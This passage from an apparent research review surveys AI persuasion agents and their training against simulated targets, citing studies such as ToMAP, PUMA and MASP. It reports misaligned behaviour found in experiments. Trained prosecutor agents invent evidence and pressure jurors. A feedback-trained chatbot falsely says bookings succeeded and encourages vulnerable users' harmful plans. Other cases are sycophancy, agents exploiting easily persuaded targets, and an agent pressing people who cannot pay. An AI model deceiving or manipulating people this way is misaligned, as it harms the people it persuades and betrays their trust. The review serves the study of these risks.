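Zhang and colleagues ran the system on 525 scenarios from 35 domains, with GPT-4o mini playing every target and at most four rounds per conversation. MA²P raised the success rates of all five models they tried, by 20 to 34 percentage points. GPT-5 mini, for example, went from 51% to 72%. For GPT-4o mini they also added the modules one at a time:

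| Version | Success rate | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader alone | 45% | |
| With Perception | 57% | 12 points |
| With Perception and World Model | 66% | 9 points |
| Full system, with Configurator and its record of successes | 79% | 13 points |

The last step adds slightly more than Perception does, even though Configurator chooses a principle before the target speaks. World Model then fits that principle to the target, so the contributions aren't cleanly separate. Still, a good part of the improvement seems to come from knowing what usually works on a given subject, which an agent could use with anybody.

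The test was also lenient. The simulated target was instructed to accept once the conversation had satisfied its belief and its desire, which comes close to assuming that accurate inference persuades. The judge, another copy of GPT-4o mini, counted clear interest as success. In one example, the agent had to persuade a woman, Emily, to leave her boyfriend, and the judge declared success when she said that maybe she needed to think about what she truly wanted. Two master's students who together compared 400 pairs of dialogues also preferred MA²P, but they only read the dialogues, and nobody was trying to persuade them.

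Splitting the work among several agents doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt an earlier multi-agent persuader from its published description, *Persuasion Games with Large Language Models* (Karande, Santhosh and Bhatia, 2024). With GPT-4o mini, the rebuilt system succeeded 43% of the time, slightly less than the plain model. With DeepSeek-V3, it succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the plain model. These results are weak evidence about the original system, because Zhang and colleagues had no access to its code and had to adapt the method to their scenarios.

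Modules can also make text more impressive without estimating the target's state. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built a debating system in which one module works out which replies the rules of debate allow, others draft sentences, another picks the most persuasive ones and the last removes overlap. The system records what each side has claimed but does not estimate what the opponent wants or feels. The researchers staged 192 debates about British politics between 13 students and nine versions of three language models, some with these modules and some without.

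Crowdworkers who read excerpts ranked all nine versions above every student for persuasiveness. A formal scoring system, which decides a debate by who concedes or withdraws a claim, ranked the models much lower, and the multi-agent versions widened the gap between the two rankings. The agents couldn't have tailored their arguments to the crowdworkers, who read the debates afterwards. This is decent evidence that fluent argument impresses people even when the speaker infers nothing about them, though Robinson and colleagues asked readers which speaker was more persuasive, not whether their own opinions had changed.

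### Rehearsing the conversation

A planner can also try out several strategies on a simulated target before it sends anything. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) describes GDP-Zero, a system that does this when asking people to donate to the charity Save the Children. GDP-Zero uses ChatGPT, without further training, to suggest strategies, write the messages and play the target.

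Suppose this system has to answer Maya's remark about money. It picks a strategy, such as an emotional appeal, writes a message of that kind and generates a reply that Maya might give. It then adds the question "Would you like to make a donation?" to the imagined conversation and has the model answer as Maya several times. The share of favourable answers becomes the value of that line of play. The system repeats this many times and builds a tree of possible conversations. At each branch $s$, it tries the strategy $a$ with the highest value of

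$$Q(s,a) + c\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the strategy's average value so far, and $N$ is the number of times the system has tried it. The second term is large for strategies the system has rarely tried, and $c$ sets the weight of that term. At the end, the system picks the strategy it has tried most often and sends the best message it wrote for that strategy.

GDP-Zero stores only the sequence of strategies at each branch and can generate new wording on later visits, because a single odd reply from the simulated Maya could distort everything that follows it. It keeps no explicit estimate of Maya, so anything it infers about her appears only in her simulated replies. If those replies are typical of an average donor, the system will plan for that donor instead of for Maya.

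More search produced better messages but took much longer. With ChatGPT as the judge, messages chosen with five simulations did no better than plain ChatGPT's. With fifty simulations, they won 59.3% of comparisons against plain ChatGPT, but the run time rose from 18 seconds to 740. Plain ChatGPT already beat the human persuaders' original replies 88.8% of the time, and using fifty simulations raised that only to 89.8%.

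Yu and colleagues also had 111 crowdworkers talk to one of three systems. Those who talked to GDP-Zero reported a larger increase in their intention to donate than those who talked to plain ChatGPT (4.30 against 3.77 out of 5), and found it less manipulative. Their stated probability of donating was not significantly different (0.79 against 0.73). These responses came from the targets themselves, but the survey recorded what they said they would do rather than whether they donated.

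PPDPP, a system by Deng and colleagues, avoids the long wait by practising in advance. A small model reads the conversation and picks the strategy, and a large model writes the message. The small model first learns from human dialogues labelled with strategies, then practises on simulated targets while a third model scores the results. The success rate in emotional support rose from 76.9% with plain prompting to 84.6%, and in tutoring from 69.0% to 84.1%.

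They also tested it on bargaining, with the agent as the buyer. On a scale where 0 is the seller's target price and 1 is the buyer's, practice raised the average result from 0.23 to 0.34, with failed negotiations counted as 0. The share of conversations that ended in a deal fell from 66% to 61%, because the planner was rewarded for a better price and had learned to press harder.

*Planning Like Human*, by He, Liao and colleagues, combined these two systems, using a quick trained planner for familiar situations and tree search for new ones. *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (2025) dropped the simulated users, which it describes as a source of bias. It also replaced the fixed lists of strategies with strategies extracted from records of real conversations. Other researchers train the persuading model itself against simulated targets, as in ToMAP.

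### An estimate that lasts between rounds

PUMA, the system in *Know You Before You Speak*, carries its estimate of the person's state from round to round, along with notes on how that person tends to talk and react. *Know You Before You Speak* tests PUMA on motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that tries to draw out a client's own reasons for change. PUMA mainly estimates the client's stage: not yet seeing a problem (precontemplation), seeing one but having no plan (contemplation), or making concrete plans (preparation).

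In each round, PUMA first predicts how the client will respond. It compares the actual reply with the prediction, corrects the estimate and the notes, and then chooses an action $a$ that makes the following quantity small:

$$G(a) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(q(s_{t+1}\mid o_{t+1},a))\big]}_{\text{uncertainty left after the reply}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_{\text{pref}}(o_{t+1})\big]}_{\text{distance from the preferred reply}}.$$

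Here $q$ is the estimate of the client's next state $s_{t+1}$ after the reply $o_{t+1}$, and the entropy $H$ measures how uncertain that estimate is. The second term is small when the action is likely to produce the kind of reply the agent wants. PUMA sets the weights to 0.4 for the first term and 0.6 for the second.

Unlike the bike shop's agent, PUMA values reducing uncertainty for its own sake, so it may ask a question whose answer won't change what it does. In practice the formula is more of a guide than a calculation. The published prompt contains the current estimate, the notes and a list of 17 counselling actions. It instructs the model to consider what it still needs to learn and what would move the client forward, then return the name of one action.

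One simulated client smokes and is unsure about an inhaler for Sarah, a child with asthma. In the first three rounds, PUMA asks open questions and reflects the client's worries back, and the client's readiness to change dips slightly. PUMA then infers that a lack of information is holding the client back, so it explains what the inhaler does and how safe it is. It then raises second-hand smoke, and the client mentions smoking only while Sarah is at school. By the eighth round, the client is asking for regular check-ins and help with quitting.

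Running on Qwen3-8B, PUMA brought 75.9% of its simulated clients to preparation, compared with 52.0% for the best competing system. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 83.0% and 59.0%. When the researchers removed both the notes and the special rule for choosing actions, PUMA's rate on Qwen3-8B fell to 55.2%, so most of its lead came from how it used its estimate of the client's state.

The simulator favoured agents like PUMA, however. Each simulated client had a hidden profile of beliefs, motives and acceptable plans. A counsellor's action had only a tenth of its normal effect on readiness unless the message resembled a sentence from that profile, so a good generic message had little chance of succeeding. The results show that PUMA is better than its rivals at finding what is in a profile, since it covered 62% of the relevant sentences and the best rival covered 34%. They can't show that real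 clients respond only to messages about themselves, and the researchers claim no clinical benefit.

### How a loop fails

An agent may settle on a wrong estimate early and keep it. In Deng and colleagues' tutoring test, the elaborate prompts fell behind the plain one after three rounds, which the researchers attribute to the agents getting stuck in a wrong decision. Some designs make this more likely. MA²P never reconsiders the principle that Configurator picked at the start. PUMA's instructions allow only small local corrections, which should stop it from overreacting to one strange reply but will also slow its recovery from a bad first guess. TTBYS uses its summaries to keep a mistaken intention from affecting later inferences, and without them its accuracy on desires fell from 72.8% to 64.7%.

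A system may also estimate a person's state correctly without changing its message to suit. Zhang and colleagues had an undergraduate talk to their systems without knowing which was which. In one conversation, about a public speaking course, the student objected that classes were a bother and that their salary hadn't arrived yet. The plain model said it understood the worry about time and money, then called the course an investment. It mentioned paying in instalments only after two more objections. MA²P suggested recorded classes and waiting until payday right after the first objection. The researchers picked out this one conversation, but it fits their module test, where turning the estimate into a concrete strategy added 9 points to the result with Perception.

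Repetition is easier to spot. With the client who was unsure about the inhaler, two of the systems compared with PUMA kept asking versions of the same question about the client's feelings. After twenty rounds, each had uncovered three of the six relevant concerns, and the client still had no plan. PUMA's prompt includes an instruction to avoid repeating an action. The simulator gives less credit for returning to a concern the counsellor has already raised, so it may exaggerate the harm of repetition. Still, a real client would probably have left long before round twenty.

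Drift from the goal has the least evidence. Zhang and colleagues name it as a problem but never measure it separately. TTBYS sometimes used material from its stored examples that had little to do with the conversation, and the judges rated it slightly less consistent than plain GPT-5. An agent can also drift towards what the other person wants. In the bargaining test, ChatGPT closed more deals than two open models but got worse prices, and Deng and colleagues concluded that it was more inclined to compromise. If Maya said money was tight, a fundraiser with the same tendency might agree that her donation for the wells could wait.

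## Training persuaders against simulated targets

Most of the systems described so far infer and plan during the conversation. Reinforcement learning moves much of that work into training. The agent holds thousands of conversations with a simulated target, a program scores how far the target moved, and the training algorithm makes the agent more likely to send messages like the high-scoring ones. After enough training, the agent can answer Maya's worry about waste with the audited accounts without first working out that the worry calls for them, because similar answers scored well in training.

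In the language of the field, the agent is a policy, a rule that gives every possible next message a probability. Several of the studies below adjust it with some form of an algorithm called GRPO, which runs a group of conversations from the same starting point and compares their rewards $R_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}.$$

Suppose four attempts to persuade the same simulated donor receive rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The average is 0.25, so training makes the messages in the fourth conversation more likely and those in the other three less likely. Training usually also includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

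The training procedure doesn't explicitly require the agent to infer the target's state of mind, so the agent will learn to do so only if this earns more reward than sending every target the same strong argument.

### Predicting objections

*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) gave an agent help inferring its target's state and measured the benefit. The study trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, to argue for one side of a controversial claim. It took the training topics from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The simulated target was another model, Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to start out opposed.

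Before each message, the agent's own model lists reasons why somebody might hold the opposite view, and three of these counterclaims go into its prompt. A separate classifier estimates from the conversation how strongly the target agrees with each one. In one example, the agent argues against the office of US vice president, and its prompt includes the target's estimated agreement with three counterclaims: 8 out of 8 that the vice president helps with executive and diplomatic duties, 7 out of 8 that the country needs a successor ready, and only 4 out of 8 that the tie-breaking vote in the Senate matters. The agent might therefore concentrate on the Senate vote.

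The classifier is a small network on top of a standard text encoder. It learned from about 25,000 opinions that Qwen2.5-7B had generated during earlier training runs. On new conversations, it predicted the correct level of agreement, out of five, 59.6% of the time. GPT-4o was correct 39.7% of the time when prompted to guess, and chance is 20%.

After each reply, the target rates its agreement with the claim $Q$ and with the opposite claim $\neg Q$, from 0 to 4. Language models sometimes agree with both, so the score combines the two ratings:

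$$S = 0.5 + \frac{s(Q) - s(\neg Q)}{8}.$$

A message that moves the target from $S$ to $S'$ earns

$$r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{S'-S}{1-S} & \text{if } S' \ge S,\\[2ex] \dfrac{S'-S}{S} & \text{if } S' < S. \end{cases}$$

The denominator is the distance left to move in that direction. Going from 0.50 to 0.75 covers half of that distance and scores 0.5. Going from 0.75 to 0.875 is a step half as large but also scores 0.5, because Han and colleagues assume that the last doubts are the hardest to remove. Smaller terms penalise repetition and long messages.

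This reward makes ToMAP a greedy agent. It scores each message only on the change that comes right after it, so a question gets no credit for a benefit that appears two rounds later. Han and colleagues split conversations up this way because they found it hard to train on whole ones.

### Where ToMAP's gain comes from

The table gives the average rise in the target's agreement over three rounds, in percentage points. Each figure for a single target is an average over three sets of topics.

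| Agent | Against Qwen2.5-7B (the training target) | Against Llama 3.1-8B | Against Phi-4 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B before training | 8.44 | 5.38 | 21.47 | 11.76 |
| Qwen 3B, reinforcement learning only | 14.70 | 12.88 | 16.21 | 14.60 |
| Qwen 3B, ToMAP | 19.19 | 11.25 | 21.99 | 17.48 |
| Llama 3B before training | 10.07 | 7.85 | 19.19 | 12.37 |
| Llama 3B, reinforcement learning only | 19.03 | 17.66 | 28.61 | 21.76 |
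| Llama 3B, ToMAP | 23.83 | 18.86 | 30.35 | 24.35 |

The inference modules added 2.88 points for Qwen and 2.59 for Llama. Plain reinforcement learning added 2.84 points for Qwen but 9.39 for Llama, more than three quarters of Llama's total improvement. So an agent can become much more persuasive through reinforcement learning alone, without explicitly estimating what the target thinks.

The modules didn't always help. With them, the Qwen agent did worse against Llama 3.1 on all three sets of topics, and the Llama agent did worse on one set against Llama 3.1 and one against Phi-4. Against Phi-4, reinforcement learning made the Qwen agent less persuasive, and adding the modules brought it back to roughly where it had started. The classifier may misclassify other models' opinions because it was trained only on Qwen2.5-7B's, but that can't fully explain these results, since the Llama agent still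 benefited from the classifier in most of the tests on unfamiliar targets.

Results against the training target give better evidence that the estimates matter. Giving the modules' output to the untrained Qwen agent changed its score from 8.44 to 8.18, so the information didn't help an agent that hadn't been trained to use it. Taking the information away from the trained agent cut its score from 19.19 to 14.47. An agent trained with the counterclaims but without the attitude estimates scored 11.86, less than one trained with plain reinforcement learning.

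Han and colleagues also trained a version that received the target's true attitudes, which they got by asking the target. This version scored 19.42, hardly better than the version using a classifier that misses the exact attitude level 40% of the time. Near misses may be good enough for choosing an argument. Alternatively, the attitude scores may help partly by making the agent think longer about what to say, since its private reasoning grew during training. An agent trained on shuffled attitude scores would help separate these explanations, but the published comparisons don't include one.

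The modules seem to matter more in longer conversations. When Han and colleagues extended the test to ten rounds, the agent trained with plain reinforcement learning stopped improving and then got slightly worse. ToMAP kept improving and finished 10.64 points ahead.

### Rewards from inside the target

ToMAP's training program prompts the target for its opinion. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead reads the target's opinion from the probabilities inside the model that plays the target. The paper's simulator, PersuArena, gives each target a hidden reason for resisting: a firm belief, a threat to its identity, a dislike of being pushed, or mixed feelings. The target's instructions also make it react to bad technique. For example, if the agent uses the same strategy more than twice without progress, the target becomes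 permanently resistant to that strategy.

After each reply, the training program makes a temporary copy of the conversation and puts three yes-or-no questions to the copy. Does the persuader understand what worries me? Is the persuader persuasive? Am I more open to this than before? For each question the program subtracts the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes", and the average is the belief score $B_t$. The reward for the round is

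$$r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}.$$

Rewarding the change keeps the agent from getting credit for a target who was friendly to begin with. A larger reward depends on how the conversation ends, ranging from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection. Without this larger reward, an agent could keep making the target feel understood and never ask for a decision.

An agent built on Qwen3-4B and trained this way won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios. The best version trained without the round-by-round reward won 35.8%, and the best of five off-the-shelf models won 25.8%. Outright rejection was uncommon for every system, and they differed mostly in how many conversations never reached a decision. This suggests that the trained agent had become better at resolving doubts, or at least this simulator's doubts. The agent never sees the belief scores, so any estimate of the target that it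 learned to make is implicit. The training requires questioning a copy of the target, so it can't be done with real people.

Zeng et al. instead represent the estimate explicitly, as 81 numbers describing the target's personality. Their system updates these numbers after each exchange, uses them to choose among 27 strategies, and retrieves a suitable sentence from a collection of human fundraising conversations. The reward weights agreement and the amount donated at 0.4 each, and a penalty for the target changing their mind at 0.2. Adding the personality numbers raised the total reward, and adding the penalty reduced the number of broken promises.

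However, it is unclear what the 81 numbers describe when the donor is simulated. Zeng et al. trained the predictor on survey answers from real people, but the simulated donor is a language model with no fixed personality, so the estimate can't be right or wrong about the donor's personality as it could be about Maya's. It may still usefully summarize how the donor has been talking.

### Soft users

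One of Zeng et al.'s simulated donors is told that people like it are a great relief. It answers, "Let's make a real impact together, shall we?" and offers to give. When the agent asks how much, the donor starts speaking as the persuader. It asks whether two dollars would feel comfortable for the agent and adds that this could feed five children for a month.

Researchers call a simulated target that gives in easily a soft user. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever raises the reward, so an agent trained against a soft user may learn to ask early and often. Its success rate then rises while its skill with reluctant people stays the same or gets worse. Language models can give in very easily. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy on questions from a test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 55.9% to 27.3% after a persuader argued for wrong answers for three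 rounds. GPT-4o is an old model now, but many simulated targets are smaller and weaker.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, respond by training the target too. Their system, MASP, describes the target's hidden state with a written belief, desire and intention, and with three numbers for receptivity, commitment and mood. A program turns all of this into one long list of numbers, $z_t$. Two models estimate it:

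- The *teacher* reads the dialogue, the goal and any profile of the target. Its estimate $z_t$ counts as the true state when the program calculates rewards, and the researchers freeze it so that training can't bend the yardstick.
- The *student* reads only the dialogue. Its estimate $\hat z_t$ goes into the agent's prompt.

Each task also has a desired end state $z^*$. For the charity Save the Children, this is someone who trusts the organisation, wants to help children and intends to donate now. Leaving out some weights, the target's progress from its starting state $z_0$ is

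$$s_t = \frac{(z_t - z_0)\cdot(z^* - z_0)}{\lVert z^* - z_0\rVert^2},$$

which is 0 at the start and 1 on arrival. In the charity task, the agent and the target then receive opposing rewards:

$$r^{\text{agent}}_t = \Delta s_t - 0.25\,\lVert \hat z_t - z_t\rVert^2, \qquad r^{\text{target}}_t = -\Delta s_t + 0.5\,q_t.$$

$\Delta s_t$ is the progress made in that round. $q_t$ is +1 if a judge, also a language model, rates the target's reply as rational and −1 if it doesn't. A target rewarded only for preventing progress would learn to refuse everything. The $q_t$ term rewards it for changing its mind when the agent has given it a good reason, and for holding out otherwise. Training alternates between the agent and the target, so the agent faces a target that keeps adapting.

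The penalty for inaccurate inference affects the agent indirectly, because the student makes the estimate and the program trains the student separately. The agent can lower the penalty only by steering the conversation so that the target's replies are easier to interpret, perhaps by asking questions.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 99 charity conversations with a "hard user", the target they had trained to resist. The supervised agent in the table learned by imitating human persuaders. The planner follows the same hand-designed conversation plan as MASP but was not trained against an adapting target.

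| Agent (Qwen3-4B) | Success rate | Success rate, counting only rational conversations |
|---|---|---|
| MASP | 0.788 | 0.566 |
| Planner only | 0.616 | 0.384 |
| Supervised agent | 0.576 | 0.455 |

The second column counts only successes in which the target's replies were consistently rational up to the point of success. More than a quarter of MASP's successes fail this test, so even a target trained to resist often gives in for no good reason. MASP's lead over the supervised agent in this column is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.24.

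The hand-designed plan, which has the agent establish the subject first and later prompts it to ask for a donation, matters a great deal. Without the plan, the trained agent's success rate was 0.626, about the same as with the plan but no training. When the researchers removed only the opening part, the success rate was still 0.727, but the rational success rate halved to 0.283. The agent had started asking for money sooner, and the targets were agreeing before they had heard a reason to, which is the soft-user problem the experiment was designed to solve.

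The results were worse in a bargaining task where the agent was the buyer. The seller that had been through adversarial training was easier to beat than the one that only imitated human sellers. MASP succeeded in 68.9% of its conversations with the trained seller, but only 7.3% counted as rational successes. The researchers had set the reward's weight on rationality to zero for this task. Training a target to resist can evidently produce another user who is too easy to persuade if the reward leaves out rationality.

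Of the 21 conversations MASP lost in the charity task, ten involved repeated pressure and eight involved a target with money problems. In some of them, the agent kept asking after the target had clearly said it couldn't afford to give.

### What success with a model says about people

A high success rate shows that the agent can persuade the model it trained with, and sometimes a few others. MASP's success rate stayed at 0.737 or above across three different simulated donors, which is decent evidence that it hadn't just learned one simulator's quirks. But all three donors were simulations, and they may well share weaknesses that people don't have. The choice of target matters a lot even among language models. In ToMAP's experiments, the untrained Qwen agent moved Phi-4 four times as far as it moved Llama 3.1.

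A simulated donor also spends no money when it agrees to donate, and it can't leave the chat from lack of interest unless the simulator's rules allow it. In the human fundraising conversations that Zeng et al. and Liu, Zhang and colleagues both used, some people agreed to donate and then gave nothing.

Human checks in these studies mostly don't test whether the persuader would work on people. Han and colleagues asked experts to read 100 conversations and guess how the simulated target felt at the end. The experts matched the target's stated attitude 78% of the time, so that attitude usually fit what the target had said. The check did not test whether the same arguments would have persuaded the experts, or how closely simulated changes of belief resemble human ones.

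This kind of training can also work on people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies in which training on whether users were convinced made models more persuasive. Simulated results are a poor guide to the size of the effect on people, but they are more useful for finding out which tactics a reward encourages, because those tactics are visible in the transcripts.

### Invented evidence

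In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained agents to act as prosecutors in cases tried at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence, and a factual claim with no basis in that list counts as fabricated. A simulated juror reports the probability that it would convict, and the agent's reward is essentially how much that probability rises over three rounds.

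Training an agent built on Qwen3-4B increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86 against a stubborn juror, who starts at 0.1. Fabrications went from about one per trial to more than six, though nobody had told the agent to lie. It also misrepresented real evidence more often and pressured the juror with lines like "I urge you to update your belief". The fabrication carried over to two tasks the agent hadn't trained on, selling house viewings and giving nutrition advice.

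The reward explains a lot of this. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 conversations, controlling for the strength of each case and the agent's instructions, and found that misrepresentation, pressure and false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with a conviction. Logical argument was also associated with a conviction, but the reward doesn't distinguish between a good argument and a made-up witness, so training reinforces whatever works and is easy to find.

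The agent used false information in 73% of trials after training against a neutral juror and in nearly all trials after training against the stubborn one, which complicates the case for tougher targets. A target that is persuaded only by good reasons should discourage lying, but only if it can tell which reasons are good. MASP's judge looks for honest reasons, but a judge that sees only the conversation can't distinguish a real statistic from an invented one.

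Some of the fabrications may be mistakes rather than lies. In one case, Francis Smith is accused of murdering Thomas Millwood in 1804, during a panic about a ghost in Hammersmith. The agent claims that nobody reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing, which isn't in the evidence. Wei and colleagues asked agents whether claims like this were true, both during a trial and outside it. Agents that had trained for longer accepted more of the same false claims, and they made more mistakes during a trial than outside one. So training seems to have damaged the agents' grasp of the evidence as well as their honesty.

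The obvious remedies had little lasting effect. Telling the agents which tactics were off limits made them use those tactics less at first, but they went back to them during training, even when they acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning. Agents taught to recognise fabrications learned to do so almost perfectly, but their behaviour barely changed.

Penalising each forbidden tactic was more effective. It cut forbidden tactics per trial by 57% for Qwen3-4B and 55% for Qwen3-8B. It also limited the gain in persuasiveness, as the juror's shift grew by only 27% and 26%, compared with 76% and 132% when the reward ignored tactics. Starting from honest examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, improved both measures, with forbidden tactics falling by 72% and 61% and the shift growing by 31% and 49%. Pressure tactics were easier to remove than distortions of the facts.

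### Training on approval

A company that trains a chatbot to please its users can reward manipulation without intending to build a persuader. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through.

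In another task, users asked for support with personal problems, and some wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal. Williams and colleagues set up the task so that only 2% of users would reward such encouragement. The background text described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. After training, the chatbot encouraged the vulnerable users' harmful plans and gave everyone else sensible advice. The same thing happened when the text distinguished the vulnerable users in ways other than calling them gullible.

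No single reply would please both groups, so the chatbot could get the highest reward only by inferring which group it was talking to. The experiment shows that training can lead a chatbot to tailor its replies to a profile, but not that a chatbot can discover a weakness over the course of a conversation, because the clues were in the opening text and each of these conversations lasted one round.

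Williams and colleagues struggled to remove the behaviour. In the support task, it largely survived even when as much as 75% of the training data came from standard safety datasets. When they used another model to filter out harmful conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of their trips, asking one whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, the model that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original.

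Companies also train models on real users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a system that learned from the "Love" reactions people gave to a chatbot's messages. Across ten updates, the system's predictions of how often people would react this way correlated at 0.95 with how often they did. The paper advises against using this signal alone because it mainly captures a positive tone.

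The best-known case outside the laboratory is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the later account, it added that the update had introduced a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal.

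OpenAI's account is evidence that rewarding approval can go wrong with real people, but the company had changed several things at once, including memory, and couldn't attribute the problem to the ratings alone. The account describes a chatbot that had become too agreeable in general, and gives no sign that it had learned to identify the users most susceptible to flattery.

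## How accurately models track a person's changing beliefs

An agent that acts over many rounds of dialogue needs to track what a person currently believes, and the beliefs of a simulated person used for training should change roughly the way real people's do. To check either, researchers need a record of what real people believed at each point in a conversation. Most persuasion experiments don't provide one because they measure opinions only before and after the conversation.

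Suppose Maya and another visitor, Tom, rate their trust in the charity from 0 to 100. Both start at 30 and finish at 50, so a before-and-after survey records the same 20-point gain for each. But Maya might have gone to 60 after the agent's first message and then dropped to 58, 52 and 50 after the next three, while Tom rose to 35, 40, 45 and 50. Someone who wanted to improve the agent would need to know that its later messages lowered Maya's trust and raised Tom's.

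### A rating after every message

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* describes PersuasionTrace, a platform that records how a person's agreement with a claim changes during a conversation. GPT-5 held 255 conversations, each with a different person, and most lasted four rounds. Each person rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of GPT-5's messages and at the end. GPT-5 argued for the claim if the first rating was 50 or below and against it otherwise. It was instructed to keep its messages short and was allowed to lie.

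People moved towards GPT-5's side significantly more than a control group did, whether they typed, spoke aloud or discussed a decision of their own, such as leaving a stressful job. The control group rated a claim while chatting about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. This comparison matters because GPT-5 always argued against the person's first answer, so somebody who carelessly entered 95 would probably enter a lower number next time and look persuaded. But the control group had only nine members, so it gives at best a rough idea of how far ratings would shift without persuasion.

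The researchers used an algorithm to sort 84 people who had discussed the claim "Social media are making people stupid" into two groups by how their ratings changed over time. One group of 44 people barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on average. The other 40 people ended about 44 points closer. Their ratings moved a long way early on, then drifted partly back and settled. An agent that estimated this second group's beliefs after its first message or two and never updated the estimate would have overestimated how far it had persuaded them.

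The researchers told the algorithm to find two groups, and it separated people mainly by how far their beliefs moved, so the result doesn't establish that there are two kinds of people. Those who agreed more strongly with the claim at the start were more likely to be in the group that moved, perhaps because their agreement had more room to drop. The early movement fits *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), which found that both people and language models changed position less often as their conversations went on, with a steeper decline for people.

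PersuasionTrace also scored GPT-5's messages for logic, emotion and claims to credibility. Among 32 people who discussed standard debating topics, those who received more claims to credibility changed their views less, and the same pattern appeared in 750 debates from an earlier study. Such claims may put people off, or GPT-5 may have made more of them when someone was already resisting.

### Does asking change the answer?

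People don't normally rate the same claim six times in ten minutes during a conversation, and the researchers warn that repeated questions may encourage people to settle on an answer. Someone who has just entered 80 may not want to look fickle by entering 40 a minute later.

The best evidence on whether asking people the same question twice biases the results comes from survey experiments. In *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston compared survey designs across six studies and found that asking a question before and after the experimental treatment made the results much more precise and introduced little or no bias. For *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) reran six classic political science experiments on 13,163 American adults. They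 also found very little bias, though repeated questions made the measured effects slightly smaller.

If the same holds for conversations, ratings collected after every message will slightly understate how much people's beliefs change. But six questions in a chat are a heavier burden than two in a survey, so these findings are only partly reassuring. A direct test would be to ask half of the participants for ratings after every message and the other half only at the beginning and end, then compare the two groups' final ratings.

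### A simulated target built from linked beliefs

The researchers also built a simulated target and compared it with people. An opinion about a claim usually depends on other opinions. For example, someone who thinks short videos damage the attention span has a reason to think social media are making people stupid. The simulated target therefore stores a small network of three or four related beliefs for each claim, along with the probability of each belief given the others.

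After each message from the persuader, a language model splits the message into separate claims. It scores each one for its direction, its relevance to each belief and its use of logic, emotion or credibility. The program then updates the network, and a language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs. In the update, a claim that supports the persuader's side multiplies the odds of a belief by

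$$1 + f u,$$

where $u$, from 0 to 1, is how clearly the claim supports that side, and $f$ combines its relevance with how well its style works on this target. A claim that points the other way divides the odds by the same kind of factor.

As an illustration, suppose the persuader cites a study on short videos, with $f = 0.6$ and $u = 0.8$, and the target initially assigns a probability of 0.50 to the belief that short videos damage attention. The multiplier is 1.48, which raises that probability to 0.60. If the main claim has probability 0.8 when the belief is true and 0.3 when it is false, the target's agreement with the main claim rises only slightly, from 0.55 to 0.60.

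The table compares this target with a plain language model playing a person, and with a plain model whose prompt also described the network.

| Target | Human-likeness, out of 100 | Error in matching real people's beliefs | Rank of a persuader that only repeats the claim, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of beliefs | 81.3 | 0.143 | 6th |
| Plain model | 64.7 | 0.145 | 2nd |
| Plain model with network in prompt | 64.2 | 0.145 | 1st |
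| Real people | 80.0 | 0.151 | |

The human-likeness scores come from GPT-5.4, which read 50 conversations of each kind along with the belief ratings. It scored the network target slightly above real people, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The result could mean the network behaves like a person, or only that its behavior has the features GPT-5.4 scores as human-like.

The errors in the next column come from a test against real ratings. The researchers gave each simulated target the starting beliefs of a real participant, ran a conversation, and compared the result with that of another real person who had started with similar beliefs. The three targets had nearly equal errors, although the judge had put the network almost 17 points ahead. Real people matched one another no better, which suggests that starting beliefs alone are a weak guide to where a particular person will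 end up. The researchers treat this as a pilot result because it covers one claim and fewer than a hundred people.

### How the simulator changes the winner

The last column concerns a deliberately bad persuader, which sends one sentence in every round saying that the claim is true or that it is false, and never gives a reason. The researchers ran it and five leading language models against each target, with 405 conversations per pairing. The bad persuader ranked first against one of the plain models and second against the other. In one example about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments moved a plain model's belief by less than one point out of 100, while the repeated sentence moved it by 89 points.

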